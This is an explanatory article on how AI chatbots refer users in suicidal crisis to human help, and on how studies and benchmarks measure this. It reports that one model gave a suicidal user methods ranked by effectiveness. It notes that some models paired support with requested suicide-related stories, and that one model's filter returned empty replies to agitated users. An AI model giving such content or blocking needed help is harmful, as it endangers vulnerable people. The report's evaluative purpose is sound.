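Some companies avoid the issue by excluding minors. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be 18 or older. Common Sense Media recommends that teenagers not use Claude for emotional support, because a general assistant can't reliably choose between informing, listening and referring. It does credit Claude with providing crisis resources when users signal self-harm. Some teenagers will use Claude anyway. If one of them reveals their age while talking about suicide, the company should finish the conversation under its policy for minors before closing the account, because closing it immediately would cut them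 off when they may be in danger.

The offer at level 2 prevents almost no harm in a country that has no crisis line, or has one that closes at six. In the 2025 Model Spec's sample reply, the assistant tells people outside the United States to check with local health services, so someone in distress has to do the searching. The policy should instead have the assistant ask which country the person is in and give only services that the company has confirmed are open at that hour. If there are none, it could suggest a hospital emergency department, or a chat service abroad that accepts people from other countries and works in the person's language.

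More of the help then has to come from people the person knows and from the conversation itself. The assistant can help write a safety plan, ask who could stay the night, and help put the means of suicide out of reach. At level 4, the company needs to know the local law before it alerts the authorities. Attempting suicide is still a crime in some countries, so an alert to the police could lead to an arrest. In those countries, the policy should use only contacts the person has chosen.

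## Testing whether a handoff policy works

The sample policy contains several guesses, such as waiting five nights before the assistant mentions a repeated subject. A company that adopted the policy would need to find out whether it works, which involves three separate questions:

1. Does the assistant do what the policy tells it to do?
2. Do experts approve of what it does?
3. Are people better off?

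Researchers can answer the first two questions from transcripts, and nearly all published tests are about those. Answering the third requires finding out what happened to people after the chat.

An assistant can pass on the first two and fail on the third. Suppose a new policy has it ask people in Case B's position what is keeping them from calling a crisis line. It does so in 99% of test chats, and clinicians approve of 95% of its replies. Out of 1,000 real users in this position, 100 would have contacted someone under the old policy. The question persuades 30 more people to make contact, but 50 of the original 100 find it intrusive and close the app without contacting anyone, so the total falls to 80. These numbers are invented, but the Dutch helpline trial had a milder version of this problem. Its carefully tailored text didn't lead more people to click on the helpline link.

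### Four kinds of test

A **single-reply test** sends the assistant one message and grades the answer, which makes it easy to repeat thousands of times. Anthropic used it on messages that showed clear risk, and Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6%, 98.7% and 99.3% of the time. They also refused at most 0.075% of harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research. But a single reply can't show what the assistant does after the person says no to a handoff. Many real messages are also less clear, and Arnaiz-Rodriguez (2026) found that all the tested models handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly.

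A **scripted conversation** fixes the user's lines in advance and lets the assistant write its own replies. Every assistant gets the same lines, which makes comparisons fair. The September 2026 audit of refusals used this method. However, the scripted user can't react to the assistant's replies. If the assistant asks whether the pills are within reach, the user's next line may ignore the question.

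Anthropic has also tested whether a model can recover from a bad start. It had Claude models continue real conversations that users had shared as feedback, some of which older Claude models had handled badly. Opus 4.5 recovered in 91% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1.

A **simulated user** is a second language model that plays the person in distress and can respond to what the assistant says. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes an audit that used simulated users to test nine chatbots in 810 conversations of at most ten turns. The chatbots' behavior was most worrying with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and least worrying with those who had OCD. The OCD result may partly reflect how short the conversations were, because the harm of reassurance builds up when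 a person asks the same question night after night.

Simulated users may also talk differently from real ones. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymized patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic. Some testers have clinicians play the user instead.

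A **review of real chats** shows what people actually write. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. A language model flagged 800 sessions for possible suicide or self-harm risk. Ash's safety software had already caught 456 of them. Psychologists reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80, and the remaining three involved self-harm but not suicidal thoughts.

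Those three misses show that the first and third questions can have different answers. In one chat, Ash got the user to commit to contacting another person but didn't give a hotline number. In another, the user left a comment saying that the urge to cut had gone away after the chat.

The true number of misses could be higher, because a chat that both programs missed never reached a psychologist. The study also didn't count false alarms.

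### What the companies' own tests found

In October 2025, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists compare replies from its updated GPT-5 with replies from GPT-4o, in conversations chosen to be difficult. The updated model gave 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm, 42% fewer where users showed signs of emotional reliance, and 39% fewer where they showed signs of conditions such as psychosis. These figures are relative changes, like those from OpenAI's later tests of safety summaries, so they don't show how often the updated model still gave undesired answers.

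OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) does give absolute scores, from automated graders. They show how often a reply contained nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow:

| Subject of the test | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |

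The last two rows show a large improvement, but the August scores are a poor guide to how the models handled ordinary chats, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI also used the same written guidelines to teach the model and to track its progress. The scores are therefore good evidence that the model learned OpenAI's policy, which is the first question, but much weaker evidence that the policy is right.

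OpenAI has since moved towards longer and more varied tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies, and so does its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The second card also uses a new test set that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies and left out problems such as everyday stress and difficult relationships. Those evaluations would rarely have included someone like Case A, who is in no danger.

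Anthropic's models did worse over a whole conversation than on a single message. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. To pass, a model had to do things such as ask clarifying questions and offer resources without being overbearing, which is closer to what a handoff policy requires. Anthropic ran these tests without the consumer app's standing instructions, and newer models have since replaced all those tested.

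### How far experts agree

The second question depends on experts sharing a standard. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked whether they do for VERA-MH, an open test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. They simulated 90 conversations of up to 20 turns, in which language models playing ten different users talked to GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3. Three clinicians then rated each conversation on five aspects of safety.

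Agreement between the clinicians was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model using the same scoring guide agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.81, so software can apply the guide about as consistently as clinicians do. But it was less reliable at catching the worst behaviour, recognizing 77% to 85%, depending on the model, of what most clinicians had rated as having high potential for harm.

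Clinicians disagreed most about whether the chatbot guided the user to human care, the aspect that matters most for a handoff. They disagreed on it 34% of the time. Across all five aspects, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. One reason is that a single missing item, such as a crisis line open at all hours, was enough for the worst rating.

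The chatbots' most frequent serious fault was not asking questions to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe. Clinicians marked them down for this in 53% of the ratings on confirming risk.

Every author works for Spring Health, a mental health company, and holds equity in its parent or affiliate. The six clinicians also worked there, so they may agree with each other more than clinicians from different organizations would. The clinicians found how the simulated users communicated only somewhat realistic, and in most ratings the users were either more open or less open about their thoughts than the researchers had intended.

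Mpathic, a Seattle company that leading AI labs pay to improve their models, released its own results in May 2026. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that 50 licensed clinicians designed the suicide test's 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long. Clinicians also scored the replies. Of six models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, and GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harmful replies. According to GeekWire, evaluators thought GPT-5.2 wasn't always proactive enough, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did well with obvious signs of risk but less well with subtle ones. One model gave a suicidal user a list of methods ranked by effectiveness.

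Mpathic's press release *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026) gives rankings but no scores or margins of error, so readers can't tell whether first place was a clear win or a near tie. The company discloses its work for the labs and says it applies the same standards regardless.

### What the 35% figure means

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, TIME, 9 October 2026) reported on new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. The research appears to be a study from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) described the study's main result: in about 35% of conversations, models recognized that a user was suicidal but did not direct them to a hotline.

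That description is wrong. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations. For each conversation, clinicians wrote the user's lines and a checklist, averaging about ten items, and three language models judged whether the final reply met each item. The 35.3% is the share of conversations in which a model missed *at least one* checklist item about resources, counting only those in which it had fully recognized the crisis. That would be about 24% of all conversations. A reply could give a crisis line's number and still fail because it left out a safety step.

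The researchers examined 200 of these failures. The model had offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and had named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. If the sample is typical, models never offered a route to a human in about 2% of the conversations where they recognized a crisis (5.5% of 35.3%), and the final reply lacked one in about 6%. Those are serious failures, but the typical fault was incomplete or generic advice.

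The best model met 88.4% of the checklist, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. The clinicians' own sample replies scored 98.7%, but they could see the checklist while writing or editing them, so this isn't a fair measure of how a human would do. The best model also wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words compared with 320 across the models. A rough adjustment for length dropped it from first place to seventh. Naming a crisis line and explaining a safety plan take words, but someone in a crisis may not read such a long reply.

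Another model returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. Its filter blocked 34.2% of the conversations where the user was becoming more agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that only checks for harmful content would have passed all of these empty replies.

### Why the studies seem to conflict

Depending on the study, assistants either handle suicidal users almost perfectly or fail a third of the time even after recognizing a crisis. Most of the difference comes from what each study counted as a pass.

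| Test | Who supplied the user's side | What counted as a pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one message | Synthetic messages | Appropriate reply to a clear risk | 98.6% (Opus 4.5) |
| Anthropic, multi-turn | Test scenarios | Appropriate conduct over the conversation | 86% (Opus 4.5) |
| Bentley and colleagues | Language models | "Best practice" on one aspect of safety | 31% of clinicians' ratings |
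| Rein and colleagues | Clinicians, in fixed lines | Every resource item met after recognizing the crisis | 65% of conversations where the model recognized it |
| Stamatis and colleagues | Real users | No confirmed risk left without crisis resources | 99.6% of flagged sessions |

In the September audit, 99.7% of conversations had a referral in the first reply. This is compatible with Rein and colleagues' 65% because the audit counted any suggestion to contact a person, while they required every resource item on the list.

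Testers choose hard prompts, so Stamatis and colleagues are partly right that published test sets make assistants look much worse than they are in real use. But they ran the test sets on Ash's language model alone and reviewed real chats with its safety software switched on, so the software could explain some of the difference. One test set measured how often a chatbot answered questions directly, and the researchers grouped those answers with harmful content. Ash directly answered only about 5% of the lowest-risk questions, such as how many people in the United States die by suicide each year, so a low score on this measure can reflect unhelpfulness as much as safety.

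Anthropic found lower scores in longer conversations, as did Rein and colleagues. This fits the worry that safeguards weaken as a chat goes on, but the longer conversations may have been harder. Rein and colleagues tried to settle this by asking clinicians to label the safety of each turn, but withdrew the analysis because the clinicians agreed barely more than chance (an agreement score of 0.03). Almost all of their longer conversations had just three user messages, so the study provides little evidence about the third hour of a nightly chat.

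### Does any benchmark predict what happens to people?

None of these benchmarks has been shown to predict outcomes for real users at risk. Bentley and colleagues say they don't yet know whether their results generalize to real users' outcomes, and Rein and colleagues don't claim that their results correlate with real-world harm. Stamatis and colleagues studied real chats but measured safety failures, not whether people recovered. Voss reports that Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, a US text service, is unsure who follows through on referrals and whether the handoff works in practice.

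*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) scored what happened after the conversation, but only for simulated patients. It counted dropouts and suicides among patients of several AI therapists and found no significant differences between the therapists, or between them and a self-help booklet. A simulated suicide is a prediction by the model that plays the patient. It can help researchers find dangerous conversations to examine, but it can't show that real patients would fare equally well with each therapist or with the booklet.

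A company could test whether a benchmark is useful each time it releases a new model. It could give the new version to a random half of consenting users, keep the rest on the old one, and see whether the version with the higher score leads more people in distress to contact someone. One release wouldn't prove much, but after ten the company would know whether higher scores tend to go with better outcomes.

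### A trial of two policies

A randomized trial would answer the third question most directly. It could compare two policies for when someone like the person in Case B declines a crisis line. Under the first, the assistant repeats the offer after every refusal. Under the second, it asks what is keeping the person from using the line, helps with that, and offers the line again when something changes. Clinicians could reasonably support either policy. Both groups would have the same crisis banner and emergency procedure, so the trial wouldn't deny anyone help.

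The software should randomly assign each account to a policy when the user first declines a referral, and keep it there for 90 days. If it assigned each conversation separately, the same person could get both policies. Researchers should count everyone in their assigned group, including people who closed the app after one message. Leaving those people out would hide the failure in the 1,000-user example.

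This design can't show whether a policy stops people from disclosing, because everyone in the trial has already disclosed. To test a policy of sending alerts without consent, the company would have to explain the rules and randomize people before they say anything. If 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week, the company would need about 2.6 million users in each group to include 3,800 such people.

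The main outcome could be whether the user talks to another person about the crisis within 72 hours, either a counsellor or a friend. Users would report this in a short survey, and a crisis line could confirm some contacts if the user agreed. The survey should also measure distress a day and a week later, and ask about self-harm, suicide attempts and any unwanted police visits over the 90 days.

The researchers should also record later use of the assistant, but this is informative only alongside the survey. Someone who stops chatting may have found a friend to talk to, or may have given up on telling anyone.

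**How many people.** For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people with the outcome under each policy. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise in contact from 10% to 12%, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.1056 = 0.1956, and dividing by 0.02² gives 489. Multiplying by 7.84 gives about 3,800 people.

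| Outcome | First policy | Second policy | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a person | 10% | 12% | 3,800 |
| Suicide attempt | 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |
| Death by suicide | 0.1% | 0.08% | 350,000 |

The percentages are assumptions, and the sample sizes are large enough only if everyone answers the survey. In the Koko trial, almost 59% of participants never answered, and at that rate the first row would rise to about 9,400. If the people who are worst off don't answer, the results would be biased even with a bigger sample.

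The smaller trial could show that a policy increases contact, but not that it is safe. If 1% of people attempted suicide in both groups of 3,800, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend 0.45 percentage points in either direction, so the trial couldn't rule out that the second policy raised attempts by almost half.

More contact also doesn't guarantee fewer attempts. If the second policy gets 2 more people in 100 to contact someone, those 2 would have to account for the whole fall in attempts from 1% to 0.8%. Contact would need to lower their risk by 10 percentage points, which is possible only if their risk was already at least ten times the average. The company should check whether the additional contacts come from the people in most danger, and shouldn't treat a rise in contact as proof that it has saved lives.

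The biggest companies could realistically recruit 70,000 people for the larger trial. That is about 4% of the 1.8 million ChatGPT users who may show explicit signs of planning or intent each week, though only some of them would decline a referral and agree to take part. Smaller companies could pool their results if they used the same two policies and the same survey.

**Stopping rules.** An independent board should see the results during the trial and have the power to stop it. Checking five times at the 5% level gives about a 14% chance of a false positive, so the board shouldn't stop at the first significant difference. It should require strong evidence to stop the trial because one policy looks better, but accept weaker evidence if the reason is that one group has more suicide attempts. A human reviewer should also be able to take anyone out of their assigned policy if it seems to be putting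 them at risk.

**Consent.** Someone in a crisis can't properly weigh whether to join a study, so the company should ask people in advance, for example when they set up a trusted contact, and let them withdraw at any time. People who agree will probably be more trusting than average, so the results may not apply to those who fear the company will call the police. A first trial should probably exclude minors, because asking parents for permission could reveal what a teenager has kept from them.

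A company that switches everyone to a new handoff policy overnight is trying something untested on users who might die, and without a comparison group it may never notice the harm. That is a good argument for running a trial, even though some people will object to any experiment on these users. It doesn't justify running the trial in secret.

### Measures a company could game

A company that has to report a number has a reason to improve that number in the easiest way.

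| Measure | How it could improve without helping anyone | What would be harder to game |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals shown | The assistant repeats a hotline number in every reply | People who reached someone |
| Clicks on a crisis link | The app makes the button easy to press by accident | Conversations that a crisis line answered |
| Fewer suicidal statements | Users learn that such statements bring a pause or an alert | An anonymous survey of users |
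| Checklist score | The assistant writes longer replies that cover more items | Scores at a fixed length |
| Score on a public test | The company trains its model on the test | Scores on conversations that outsiders keep private |

Counting referrals is the weakest of these measures. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that in Transluce's simulations, models increasingly combined helpful and harmful behaviour in one reply. For example, a model might urge the user to seek support and also write the suicide-related story they had asked for. The company would still count that reply as a referral.

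Keeping some test conversations private is already practical. Rein and colleagues released half of their 718 conversations and kept the other half to detect models that had trained on the public ones.

Outsiders can judge a handoff policy only if the company publishes the policy, the date of each change, and which version of the app it tested. The version matters because the apps people use can behave differently from the developer interfaces that most evaluators test. The company should also report how many people its software flagged, how many accepted an offer of help, and how many are known to have reached a human. It should also check a random sample of chats and report the misses and false alarms.

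Before anyone joins a trial, the company should publish its plan and the main outcome it will measure. It should then publish the results whatever they are. Otherwise it could run five trials and announce only the one that went well. Independent researchers should also have secure access to the data, with users' permission, because totals can hide harm to the people in the greatest danger when a policy helps most people.
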